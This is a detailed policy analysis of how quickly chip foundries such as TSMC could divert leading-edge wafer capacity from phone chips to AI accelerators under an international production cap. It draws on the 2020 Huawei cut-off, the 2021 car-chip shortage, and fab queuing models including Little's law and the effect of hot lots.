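# Diverting leading-edge wafer capacity from consumer chips to AI accelerators

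## Wafer slots, chip designs and why the speed of switching matters

The main processors of smartphones, personal computers and AI data centres come from the same handful of factories, and often from the same production lines. If an international agreement limited the production of AI chips but not of phone and PC chips, how soon could those factories switch to AI chips, and how many more could they make? New factories take years to build, so a quick increase would have to come from diversion, which means giving AI chips production slots that now go to consumer chips.

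AI accelerators are chip packages built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. They already compete with phone chips for factory slots. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, AI companies increased their chip production by outbidding industries such as smartphones for those slots. A government might try to make the same shift happen faster by ordering it.

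### Production caps and breakout

A production cap is an agreed limit on how many accelerators the parties may make in a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found caps in only two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists production quotas, along with export controls and licensing, as ways to restrict the computing power available for large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow annual limits on accelerators but leave members free to trade other advanced chips with each other. Sparing consumer chips is appealing because a limit on phones would impose large costs for little apparent gain in safety.

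Scher and colleagues use "breakout" to mean an attempt to create artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone else can stop it. The term also fits attempts to develop any other AI capability that an agreement forbids. Breakout time is how long the attempt takes. Nuclear diplomats use the term for the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for a bomb. In both cases, a slow breakout gives other governments time to notice, protest, impose sanctions or intervene.

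A party's breakout time depends partly on the accelerators it already owns, which inspectors can try to count, and also on its latent production capacity, meaning the accelerators it could make if it stopped honouring the cap. Scher and colleagues give the extreme case of a world that has decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, where a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a breakout. If both were still in place, the attempt could be quick. A production cap falls between these cases because it limits the number of accelerators but leaves phone-chip lines running, with trained staff and working machines.

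Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the response window, which is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance. In the model, two countries pause AI development while their stock of computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes research can close the same gap in less time as the pause goes on. With computing power doubling every six months, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and less than six months two years later. These figures describe an imagined scenario and rest on assumed inputs, but they show how a cap might help, since slower growth in computing power would keep the window open for longer. Diversion would reduce that benefit only if the extra accelerators arrived before the other parties had responded.

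Plan A is a scenario for a negotiated slowdown between the United States and China. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes computing power built up during such a deal as "dry tinder", because it would speed up the race if the deal collapsed. The essay proposes placing each side's data centres near the other's territory, so that the owner would destroy them rather than lose them. Phone-chip lines pose a similar risk but are harder to deal with, because they are difficult to move and their owners have strong reasons to keep them.

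Inspection would help against a secret diversion. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check that a factory makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or only authorised designs. Scher and colleagues add that phone chips and accelerators are easy to tell apart. But a party that openly abandons an agreement has no need to hide what it is making. The visible difference between the chips is also little evidence of how hard it is to switch a production line from one to the other.

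### One wafer, from blank silicon to accelerator

Engineers design an accelerator by describing its circuit in code, simulating it, and turning it into a layout of transistors and wires for one node, or generation of manufacturing process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chip-making, sells its nodes under names such as N5 (a family that includes its 4-nanometre variants), N3 and N2, with lower numbers for newer processes. Each family has its own rules for the size and spacing of features, so moving a design to another family means redoing much of the layout.

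At tape-out, the designer sends the finished layout to the factory. Technicians then make the mask set, the patterned plates used to print each layer of that one design. The chip may still not work. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites a 2024 industry survey in which 14% of chip projects reported success with their first silicon and 75% ran behind schedule. These figures are a rough guide because they were self-reported in a vendor-sponsored study. Wang also cautions that AI tools can produce circuit descriptions in minutes but don't shorten the whole process nearly as much, because checking, fabrication and testing still take time.

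Fabrication starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Each blank wafer that enters production counts as one wafer start, and factories, or fabs, state their capacity in wafer starts per month. A lithography machine projects light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch material away, lay down new films or implant atoms where the pattern allows. Repeating this cycle builds up the chips layer by layer over several months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

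Wafers return to the same machines many times, and batches of different products share those machines, each with its own masks and settings. A line making phone processors on N3 can therefore, in principle, take accelerator wafers designed for N3 without a refit. But a half-made phone processor cannot become an accelerator, because its lowest layers already contain the wrong transistors. Only new wafer starts can change product, and the first of them emerge one full cycle time later, which is the period a wafer spends in the fab from start to completion.

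A finished wafer carries a grid of rectangles, the dies. Machines test the dies and saw the wafer apart, and the manufacturer discards those that fail. Yield is the fraction that works. It depends heavily on size, because defects land more or less at random and a large die is likelier to catch one. In the simplest textbook model,

Y = e^(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A the area of the die and D the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose there is one defect for every ten square centimetres. A die of one square centimetre, roughly the size of a phone processor, then has a yield of about 90%. A die of eight square centimetres, roughly the size of a large accelerator die, has a yield of about 45%. Designers soften the loss by including spare circuits and selling chips with the faulty parts switched off, so the formula is too harsh on real accelerators. The wafer nonetheless gives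 far fewer of them, simply because fewer large rectangles fit on the disc.

Besides the logic die, which does the computing, an accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Advanced packaging joins logic dies and HBM in one package; TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Packaging has its own yield, and a failure can waste both good dies and expensive memory. The package then goes through final tests, is mounted on a circuit board and is assembled into a server. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that logic dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaged roughly eight weeks before.

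A new product must also pass qualification, the tests that show that a chip, or the production line making it, is reliable enough for volume shipment.

### What a phone processor shares with an accelerator

Production of AI accelerators and consumer chips overlaps almost entirely inside the fab. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on 4-nanometre variants of N5, and AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU on 3-nanometre processes. Flagship phone processors have used the same process families. On a given node, both types of chip go through the same kinds of lithography, etching and deposition machines, and the engineers who run them need mostly the same skills.

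Phone processors and AI accelerators have much less in common beyond the fab. A phone processor uses ordinary mobile memory and a simpler package, and its dies come from a different mask set. Graphics chips for gaming PCs are more like accelerators because their dies can be large, but they generally use conventional graphics memory on the circuit board instead of HBM. A foundry that switched all its phone wafers to accelerators would therefore have many more logic dies for accelerators but, at first, no extra memory or packaging to finish them.

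Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic die production. There were plenty of wafers to divert, but little spare packaging capacity or memory to turn them into accelerators. In May 2026, however, CNAS described logic wafers as one of the tightest constraints on accelerator supply, with memory also short and packaging tight but easing. As a result, the wafer slots that phone makers hold have become more valuable to accelerator companies.

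### Who designs, who manufactures and who holds the slots

Most companies that sell advanced chips design them but own no fab, so they hire a foundry to manufacture them. TSMC opened the first dedicated foundry in 1987 and does not sell its own chips in competition with its customers. Its customers include Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, which design phone processors, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which design accelerators. The designer controls the chip's layout, but the foundry controls the machines, the process and the order in which wafers enter the queue.

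An allocation, the share of a foundry's wafer starts promised to one customer, links chip designs to wafer slots. Without one, a designer has nothing to sell, however good its accelerator is. The designer can sometimes buy capacity, but CNAS notes that longer-term contracts often tie up both logic and memory capacity, making more of it unavailable at any price.

Very few companies own leading-edge production lines. According to CNAS, TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The main alternatives are Samsung and Intel, which also design their own chips. China has an emerging supply chain that produces some notable AI chips, but export controls have kept its foundries from getting EUV machines. The three companies that make HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

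Koopmanschap and Barten see this concentration as an advantage for an agreement. With so few plants, inspectors could follow each new accelerator from fabrication to installation and, in the worst case, governments could halt production. A party planning a breakout would need only a handful of firms, but it would probably need all of them: a designer with a suitable chip, a foundry, a packaging plant and a memory maker. These firms are currently spread across Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and a government can give orders only to those within its reach.

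### Questions for comparing the episodes

No government has yet attempted a breakout of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from episodes between 2020 and 2026 in which chip capacity was reassigned for other reasons, including sanctions on a large customer, a shortage of car chips and rising demand for accelerators. These episodes differed in node, buyer and urgency, so comparing them requires a common set of questions.

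Using a free wafer slot for an accelerator requires a finished layout, a mask set for that slot's node, and a chip that has passed qualification. The easiest case is an accelerator already in volume production on the node where slots come free. An accelerator designed for N5 cannot use an empty slot on N3 unless its designer reworks it or the foundry carries out a line conversion, which refits machines installed for one node to make wafers on another.

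How easily wafers can be diverted depends on who held the allocation. Nvidia can ask TSMC to make more of one Nvidia product and less of another without taking wafers from any other customer. Taking slots from Apple is harder because it puts TSMC's contracts and long commercial relationship with Apple at risk.

The measured time for a switch in output depends on which events mark its start and end. Wafer starts can change months before any finished accelerator ships, and a company's announcement may come before or after either event. A foundry can also speed up a few batches by making them hot lots, which go first at every machine, but this makes the other batches wait longer, so a short time for one hot lot is poor evidence of how quickly a whole line can switch.

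The natural way to measure the change is in wafer starts per month, compared with the line's capacity. The total must exclude output from newly installed machines, because that is expansion rather than diversion. Converting wafers into accelerators also requires care. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that two accelerators can need very different amounts of logic, packaging and memory, depending on die size, memory configuration and yield.

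Extra logic wafers raise accelerator output only until another input runs short. Memory is the obvious candidate, and a party could try to divert that as well, since the companies that make HBM also make the ordinary memory in phones and PCs. But CNAS reports that HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte gained for accelerators would mean three to four fewer for phones and PCs.

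## Huawei's removal from TSMC in 2020: refilling leading-edge capacity at short notice

In May 2020 the US government in effect barred TSMC from taking new orders from Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company that was then its second-largest customer. This freed a large block of leading-edge wafer starts at once, and TSMC had to find other customers for them. The episode is a rare chance to see how quickly a foundry can reassign existing capacity, although the aim was not to make more accelerators.

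Huawei designed its chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon. According to Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Caught in the Crossfire as US Renews Focus on Huawei* (2020), TSMC made most of them on N7, its 7-nanometre node. These included the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones, chips for 5G base stations and servers, and an AI accelerator, the Ascend 910. The next Kirin was to use N5, which had just entered mass production.

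### The cut-off, from May to September

In a rule that took effect on 15 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), which runs US export controls, extended its licensing powers to certain goods made abroad if the maker knew they were going to Huawei. For a foundry, the rule covered chips made from Huawei's designs on certain American machines, and TSMC could not do without those machines.

A Commerce Department official told Export Compliance Daily that the rule would not apply to chips already in production by 15 May if the maker finished and shipped them within 120 days. No other customer could use Huawei's half-made Kirin chips, so an immediate ban would have left TSMC with many unfinished wafers to scrap.

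On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on 16 July, executives said the company had accepted no Huawei orders and started no Huawei wafers since 15 May, and planned no shipments to Huawei after 14 September. Washington tightened the rules again in August, and Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said Huawei's phones had "no chip supply" (Barrett, 2020). TSMC's 2020 annual report confirms that the company shipped nothing to Huawei from 15 September onwards.

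Huawei's wafer starts fell to zero on 15 May, but its unfinished wafers kept moving through the later steps for up to four months, until September. Capacity therefore opened up at the first machines in the line before the last. TSMC needed replacement starts from mid-May, but a failure to find them would not have shown up fully in shipments until the autumn, so the fourth quarter of 2020 is the best period in which to look for a shortfall.

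### Huawei's share of TSMC's business

Press reports differ on how big a customer TSMC lost. Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) puts Huawei at 14% of TSMC's 2019 sales. Frumusanu (2020), in *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*, calls it the biggest customer, with 23%. TSMC's annual report doesn't name the customers, but it lists a Customer A with 23% of 2019 revenue and a Customer B with 14%. Caixin Global ranks Apple first and Huawei second, so the 23% is almost certainly Apple's share. Counterpoint Research's estimate for Huawei, 10–15%, also fits the lower figure.

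Huawei's 14% was NT$152.9 billion, or about $5 billion. PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* gives an unconfirmed price of $9,346 for an N7 wafer. At that price, Huawei's spending would have bought about 45,000 wafers a month. The real number depends on how much Huawei spent on packaging and on cheaper, older nodes, but it was probably in the tens of thousands of wafer starts a month.

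### The rush before the deadline

Huawei bought more from TSMC in 2020 than in 2019, even though shipments stopped in mid-September. Customer B's payments rose to NT$167.4 billion, a monthly rate about 55% above the 2019 average and roughly 17% of TSMC's revenue in the first three quarters. Some of the increase reflects the higher price of N5 wafers, but much of it looks like stockpiling. Counterpoint Research also attributes part of Huawei's 2019 share to urgent orders placed because of the trade war. The gap TSMC had to fill from mid-May may therefore have been larger than 14%.

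The new Kirin 9000, made on N5, is one example of the deadline's effect. PhoneArena, citing another news site, reports that Huawei ordered as many as 15 million and received 8.8 million. AnandTech's *Huawei Announces Mate 40 Series* mentions speculation about 3–5 million, and Counterpoint Research cites a telecoms expert's figure of about 10 million. All three supply figures are well below the reported order. Huawei declined to comment.

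The rule allowed no new starts for Huawei, so deliveries depended on how many wafers TSMC had already begun by 15 May. The total of 8.8 million chips was therefore not necessarily the most that TSMC could make in four months. At 500 to 600 good dies per wafer, a plausible range for a phone processor, that total needs only 15,000 to 18,000 wafers. For comparison, TSMC was then planning a fab in Arizona that would process 20,000 wafers a month.

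The packaging date of a chip in a later Huawei laptop hints at the cycle time. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* describes a close relative of the Kirin 9000 that was packaged in week 35 of 2020, at the end of August. If TSMC followed the rule, at least 14 weeks passed between the chip's first production step and its packaging. This is only one chip, and its die may have spent some of that time in storage. Still, a customer that began ordering on 15 May would probably have received little or nothing before Huawei's last shipment left.

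### Who took the free slots

On the July call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told an analyst that the leading-edge capacity would fill up quickly, even on N5. The chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, added that in the short term "some impact is inevitable". Wei declined to explain how TSMC would fill the capacity, so there is no public record of which customers received it each week.

Losing Huawei had little visible effect on TSMC as a whole. In July, TSMC forecast that its dollar revenue would grow by more than 20% in 2020, including the effect of the new rule, and it grew by 31.4%. On the *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), in October, Huang said utilisation, the share of capacity in use, was very high "across almost all the nodes". Dollar revenue still rose by 4.4% in the fourth quarter, the first without Huawei. Huang called utilisation in that quarter "extremely high" on the *Q4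 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021).

These totals can't prove that other customers took Huawei's slots, because TSMC was also installing new machines. It shipped the equivalent of 12.4 million 300-millimetre wafers in 2020, up from 10.1 million in 2019, according to its annual report. Expansion on one node could have hidden idle machines on another, so figures for individual nodes are better evidence.

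TSMC seems to have refilled N7 quickly. *Q3 foundry revenues to grow 14%* (2020) reports that the market research firm TrendForce found N7 running at maximum utilisation in the third quarter because of demand for 5G infrastructure and for computer processors and graphics chips. Huawei's last wafers were still in production for most of that quarter, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But at the end of December, long after those wafers were finished, TrendForce's *Foundry Revenue Expected to Reach New High in 2021* reported that N7 was still nearly full because of orders from MediaTek and from AMD, which designs PC and server processors as well as accelerators.

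N7 fell from 35% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter to 29% in the fourth, which implies that N7 sales fell by about 13% in dollars. This drop fits less well with a quick refill. However, Apple was moving its newest iPhone processor from N7 to N5 at the time, and TSMC held over some finished wafers for shipment in early 2021, so the lines could have been full while sales fell. A refill that started a few weeks late would produce the same drop. The evidence supports a refill within months but doesn't rule out idle weeks on N7.

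N5, by contrast, was not completely refilled. In November, TrendForce's *Foundry Revenue Expected to Increase by 23.8% YoY in 2020* estimated its utilisation at 85–90% for the second half of the year. With Huawei gone, Apple was the only customer left on the node, and its orders for phone chips and new Mac processors did not use all the capacity HiSilicon had left. In a December release, TrendForce put utilisation at about 90% and gave the same reason.

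Neither Apple nor Huawei published its planned share of N5 capacity, so it is unknown how much of Huawei's allocation Apple absorbed. If Huawei had been due a quarter of the node's capacity, the rest was fully booked, and 10–15% of the total then stood idle, Apple would have taken 40–60% of what Huawei left.

### Ready designs as the explanation

The obvious difference between the two nodes is the number of finished designs. N7 had been in production for years, and an analyst on the October call thought it probably had a record number of tape-outs. AMD and MediaTek were already selling N7 chips, with mask sets made and qualification passed, so they only had to order more to use a free slot.

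No such queue existed for N5. TrendForce expected AMD to begin trial production of a small batch of N5 processors in 2021, and MediaTek, Nvidia and Qualcomm to start mass production on the N5 family between late 2021 and 2022. Mass production would therefore begin about a year and a half after the slots came free, at the earliest. These companies had the money and ambition to use N5, but an N7 design cannot be made on an N5 line, and a new design takes far longer to finish than a wafer takes to process.

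This suggests that a vacant slot fills quickly only if another customer has a finished design on that node. Even then, it may not fill completely. Apple had finished N5 designs and still left some capacity unused, presumably because it didn't want to make more phones and computers than it could sell. A government building accelerators for a breakout would not be limited by sales and could want as many as the lines would produce.

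The contrast between the nodes rests heavily on one firm's estimates, and some evidence contradicts them. iClarified's *TSMC's 5nm Capacity Fully Occupied With 'Significant Orders' From Apple* (2020) relays a September report from the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that Apple had filled N5 to the end of the year. Chen and Shen's *No cutback in customer orders, says TSMC chairman* reports that the chairman, Mark Liu, later dismissed rumours that cuts in Apple's orders would reduce N5 utilisation to 80% in early 2021. Huang's phrase "almost all the nodes" is consistent with N5 having been the exception, but doesn't establish that it was. If DigiTimes was right, the customer that filled the node was still the one with finished designs. That would fit the rule, but the rule would be less persuasive without the example of a partly idle node.

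A general slump in demand is an unlikely rival explanation. In July TSMC expected worldwide smartphone sales to fall by a low-teens percentage in 2020 because of the pandemic, but N7, which a slump should also have hurt, was close to full. Demand for N5 in particular may have been weak, since its wafers were expensive and, as Counterpoint Research notes, MediaTek preferred mature processes. That would explain why so few companies had N5 designs ready, but any that changed their minds in May would still have had too little time to finish one by the autumn.

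The ramp-up of N5 is harder to dismiss as a cause of the gap. The node went from 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter to 20% in the fourth. When capacity grows that fast, estimated utilisation depends on when the estimator starts counting new machines. A line may also run below its nominal capacity while engineers tune it, whoever the customers are. TrendForce expected N5 utilisation to stay at 85–90% throughout 2021, which suggests a more lasting cause than start-up problems, but TSMC was still adding N5 machines that year. On the other hand, the pandemic had delayed deliveries of N5 tools early in 2020, so TSMC had less capacity to refill than it had planned. The missing designs probably explain most of the gap, and the ramp-up some of it.

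Stockpiling made N7 easier to fill than in an ordinary year. TSMC's customers were building up inventories in case the pandemic or new sanctions interrupted supply. Huawei's removal also created some of the demand that replaced its orders. Counterpoint Research predicted in May that Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo would win the phone sales that Huawei lost, and in October an analyst described phone makers buying chips aggressively on that assumption. With weaker demand, the same slots might have stayed empty for longer, even if customers had finished designs ready.

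N7 is a better precedent than N5 for diverting capacity to accelerators on any node where an accelerator is already in volume production. Both the N5 family and the 3-nanometre processes now meet that condition. A new node whose first customers are all phone makers would be more like N5 in 2020.

### What was easy about 2020

American law barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, so TSMC did not have to take capacity from a customer that was entitled to keep it. The customers that received Huawei's slots all wanted them. A government diverting phone wafers would have to take capacity from companies such as Apple or Qualcomm, which would still hold their allocations and still be selling their products.

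The products also changed less than they would have to in a diversion to AI accelerators. On N5, Apple's phone and computer processors replaced Huawei's phone processors. The products on N7 were more varied because AMD's orders included PC and server chips, which confirms that one line can make quite different products. But smartphone chips rose from 46% of TSMC's total revenue in the third quarter to 51% in the fourth, while high-performance computing, which includes accelerators, fell from 37% to 31%.

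Most of the replacement chips needed neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, needed both. It was already being made on N7 in 2020, so Nvidia had a finished design for the capacity that Huawei left. If Nvidia had taken all of that capacity, the N7 lines would have been just as full, but the extra dies would have gone into storage until Nvidia found enough HBM and CoWoS capacity to finish them.

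## Car chips in 2021: moving priority within full factories

By early 2021 TSMC had filled most of the capacity that Huawei left with orders from other customers, and it had little to spare. When carmakers ran short of chips that winter, TSMC could quickly supply more only by making other customers wait. It gave car chips some of the wafer starts meant for other products and moved car-chip wafers to the front of the queue. This switch was far smaller than diverting phone wafers to accelerators would be, but the factories were full, as they probably would be during such a diversion.

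### Planned and achieved output

Before the shortage, carmakers cut their chip orders when the pandemic began and kept cutting them through the third quarter of 2020, according to Supply Chain Dive, a trade news site. Their demand for chips recovered suddenly in the fourth quarter, when chips for computers and games consoles were also selling fast.

Taiwan's economy minister said on 27 January 2021 that the island's big chipmakers were willing to put carmakers first, and the next day TSMC announced that it was "expediting" car chips through its fabs and reallocating wafer capacity, according to Reuters' *TSMC ramps up auto chip production as carmakers wrestle with shortages*. UMC, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, was running at 100% utilisation. Its co-president, Jason Wang, said, "It's hard to increase the capacity. It's more about re-prioritising" (Reuters, 2021).

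TSMC measured its progress in microcontroller units (MCUs), the small chips that control car parts such as brakes and windows. In a May statement printed by the Taipei Times (2021), it described "unprecedented actions" that included taking capacity from customers in other industries. It planned to make 60% more MCUs in 2021 than in 2020, and 30% more than in 2019.

On TSMC's *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), held on 15 July, C.C. Wei said MCU output in the first half was up about 30% from the first half of 2020. The full-year increase of "close to 60%" was still a forecast, and Wei now compared it with 2018 instead of 2019.

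The forecast depended heavily on the second half of 2021. If TSMC's 2020 output was evenly spread over the year, it needed to make about 90% more MCUs in that half than a year earlier, and nearly 50% more than in the first half of 2021. The comparison with 2020 also makes the plan look more ambitious than it was. If a 60% rise would take output to 30% above its pre-pandemic level, output in 2020 was about 19% below that level, and more than a third of the planned increase was a recovery from the slump.

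The increase also may not all have come from diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body, projected in *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) that chipmakers worldwide would add more than 20% to their capacity between January 2020 and January 2022. TSMC has publicly credited reallocation, but it hasn't said how much of the increase came from that rather than from new machines or higher productivity.

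Wei told carmakers to expect a much milder shortage of TSMC's chips from the third quarter, because a chip takes at least six months to pass through several tiers of suppliers and reach a car. Supply Chain Dive (2021) reports that Ford and General Motors were still stopping production at some plants in July. PCIM's *These are the latest developments on the chip shortage in 2021* (2021) describes a Volkswagen plant that stopped production in December for the rest of the year. These stoppages don't prove that TSMC missed its target, since a car needs many chips from many manufacturers.

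### Cycle times on older and newer nodes

Early in the shortage, *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, by Falan Yinug, the SIA's director of industry statistics, put the average cycle time at about 12 weeks and the range for advanced processes at 14–20 weeks, with up to six more for assembly, testing and packaging. Yinug used these figures to argue that governments should not decide who gets chips, since a government order would not speed up production. The SIA has an interest in that conclusion, but Yinug is right that an order would not shorten the cycle time.

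Newer nodes generally take longer because their wafers go through more steps. In October 2021, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put the cycle time at about three months for N5 and much longer for N3. Wei had just told investors that N3 would enter mass production in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in early 2023, because of the long cycle time.

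*Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical cycle time of 120 days, or about 17 weeks, for 2-nanometre processes. The figure comes from a presentation by Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry that promises 50 days. Ishimaru, also presenting Rapidus's approach, says an advanced wafer takes "nearly six months". Rapidus sells speed and so has a reason to make its rivals look slow, so the six-month figure is best treated as an upper limit.

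The lower figure agrees with a rule of thumb among chip engineers that 1.5 to 2 days per mask layer is a good pace. At that pace, a chip with 80 mask layers would take 120 to 160 days. TSMC does not publish its cycle time for N3, but 16 weeks is a reasonable assumption because it lies between the estimates for N5 and 2-nanometre processes.

### How many wafers are in the line

The cycle time also determines how many unfinished wafers a fab contains. Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, gives the number:

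wafers in process = wafer starts per week × cycle time in weeks

The law holds for long-run averages in any line where as many wafers leave as enter, regardless of the order in which the machines process them. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), citing supply-chain sources, puts TSMC's N3 capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. At 165,000 a month, a full line would start about 38,000 wafers a week and, with a cycle time of 16 weeks, contain about 608,000 unfinished wafers.

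N2 is smaller but growing. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) estimates that N2 will reach about 90,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026. With each wafer taking 17 weeks, roughly 350,000 would be in process at once.

These stocks are the main reason a switch is slow to show up in output. They are also why a foundry can't get more chips from a full line by starting more wafers. If the line already finishes as many wafers as it can each week, extra starts only add to the number in process, and by Little's law every wafer then takes longer.

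### Why queues lengthen in a full fab

Wafers spend much of their time in the fab waiting. They travel in batches called lots, usually of 25 wafers. In simulations reported in *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), ordinary lots took roughly two to three times their theoretical cycle time. Some of the waiting happens within the lot, because a lithography machine exposes one wafer at a time while the others wait. The rest is queuing, which happens because machines break down and lots arrive unevenly.

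FabTime's *Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2018), from a company that sells software to fab managers, gives an approximation for a single machine:

total time ÷ processing time ≈ 1 + [u ÷ (1 − u)] × V

Here u is the machine's utilisation and V measures how irregular the work is. In Kingman's formula, which *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) applies to wafer fabs, V is the average of two terms, one for variation in the gaps between arrivals and one for variation in processing times. If V is 1, the formula gives these results:

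| Utilisation | Total time at the machine, as a multiple of processing time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 98% | 50 |

The last few points of utilisation add so much delay because a busy machine has almost no idle time to catch up when it falls behind. Real fabs do better than the bottom rows suggest because they have groups of interchangeable machines, and only some of their machines run close to the limit.

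Real production data show the same pattern. *A Study on the Impact of Lot Priorities on Cycle Times* (Wartelle, Christ and colleagues, 2023) simulated 20 machines in one work area of an STMicroelectronics fab in France, using two weeks of the fab's records. Lots spent an average of 6.1 hours at the busiest machine, which was in use 93% of the time. That was about ten times the processing time. At the least busy machine, in use 38% of the time, they spent 0.4 hours, less than twice the processing time.

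The SIA counts a fab as full when its utilisation is above 80%, and by its figures the industry had been above 95% since December 2020. That left little room to add car chips, so TSMC had to start fewer wafers for other customers or let their wafers wait longer.

### Hot lots

A hot lot skips the queues, so it can save only the time it would otherwise spend waiting. DIGITIMES's *Highlights of the day* reported in February 2021 that TSMC had agreed to treat car chips as "super hot runs", and that carmakers were willing to pay extra for this. SemiMedia's *TSMC shortens lead time for automotive chips* (2021), citing the Nikkei Asian Review, says super hot runs could cut cycle time by up to 50%, from 40–50 days for most car chips to 20–25. TSMC didn't publish the times it achieved. Industry sources still expected that delivery could take three months or longer.

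FabTime distinguishes two kinds of priority. An ordinary hot lot goes next when a machine becomes free. For the most urgent lots, staff may keep a machine idle until the lot arrives, so the lot never waits. Idle time on a heavily used machine cannot be recovered, and FabTime recommends no more than one or two of these lots in a fab at once. The super hot runs of 2021 seem to have caused some of the same problems, since SemiMedia's sources warned of less efficient equipment, disrupted schedules three months later and possible yield losses.

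Even ordinary hot lots slow down everything else. In FabTime's approximation, the waiting time of the other lots rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − h)

where h is the share of the machine's total time that hot lots take up. On a machine with 85% utilisation, making 10% of lots hot gives an h of 0.085, and the others wait about 9% longer. With 25% hot lots, they wait about 27% longer. FabTime calls this a lower bound because it ignores lost machine time, and says many fabs aim to keep hot lots to 5%.

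Wartelle and colleagues found a similar trade-off. When fewer than 10% of lots were hot, the hot lots' average time in the work area fell by more than two thirds, while the other lots slowed by less than 10%. Their model covers only one work area, and hot lots would meet many more obstacles in a whole fab.

In *Putting a Price Tag on Hot Lots and Expediting in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Neuner, Haeussler and colleagues (2022) simulated a scaled-down fab with its bottleneck 95% busy. The cycle times given here are converted, using Little's law, from the costs they reported for wafers in process. When 20% of lots were hot, the hot lots' cycle time fell by about 64% and that of the others rose by about 16%. When 40% were hot, the hot lots' cycle time fell by nearly as much, but that of the others rose by about 41%. In both cases, the total time saved on hot lots was about equal to the time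 added to the others. *Trade-offs in cycle time management*, a 1992 simulation study, found that more hot lots increase both the average and the spread of the other lots' cycle times, which makes the delays harder to plan around.

Car chips were well suited to being given priority because they were a small share of production. Cars accounted for 4% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2021, compared with 42% for smartphones. A foundry can rush a few per cent of its wafers without delaying the rest much, but giving most wafers priority saves them little time because there are few others to overtake.

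### Switching a whole line, week by week

Suppose an N3 line makes only phone chips, starts 38,000 wafers a week and takes 16 weeks to finish each one. On day 0 the foundry switches every new start to an accelerator already in production. The line keeps finishing phone wafers at the old rate for 16 weeks, because the 608,000 wafers already in process are all phone wafers. Then phone output stops and accelerator wafers come out at the full rate.

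Now suppose that one in ten of the new accelerator wafers travels in a hot lot and takes eight weeks. The line's total output stays the same, so the hot lots delay the other wafers. By Little's law, the hot lots account for 3,800 × 8 = 30,400 of the wafers in process. The other 577,600 leave the line at 34,200 a week, so their cycle time rises from 16 weeks to about 16.9.

| Week after the switch | Phone wafers finished per week, no hot lots | Accelerator wafers finished per week, no hot lots | Phone wafers finished per week, 10% hot lots | Accelerator wafers finished per week, 10% hot lots |
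|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 38,000 | 0 | 38,000 | 0 |
| 9–16 | 38,000 | 0 | 34,200 | 3,800 |
| 17 | 0 | 38,000 | 30,400 | 7,600 |
| 18 onwards | 0 | 38,000 | 0 | 38,000 |

Hot lots deliver the first accelerator wafers eight weeks sooner, but by the end of week 17 the line has finished 38,000 accelerator wafers with or without them. They would help a party test a chip or equip a first data centre early, though they would make almost no difference to how many accelerators it had after a year.

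The calculation assumes that every wafer takes the average time. In practice times vary, so phone output would tail off over several weeks. Switching only some of the wafer starts would make the changes in output smaller but leave their dates much the same. Day 0 is the day of the first changed wafer start, which could come well after a government gives its order, and packaging and testing would add weeks after the wafers are finished.

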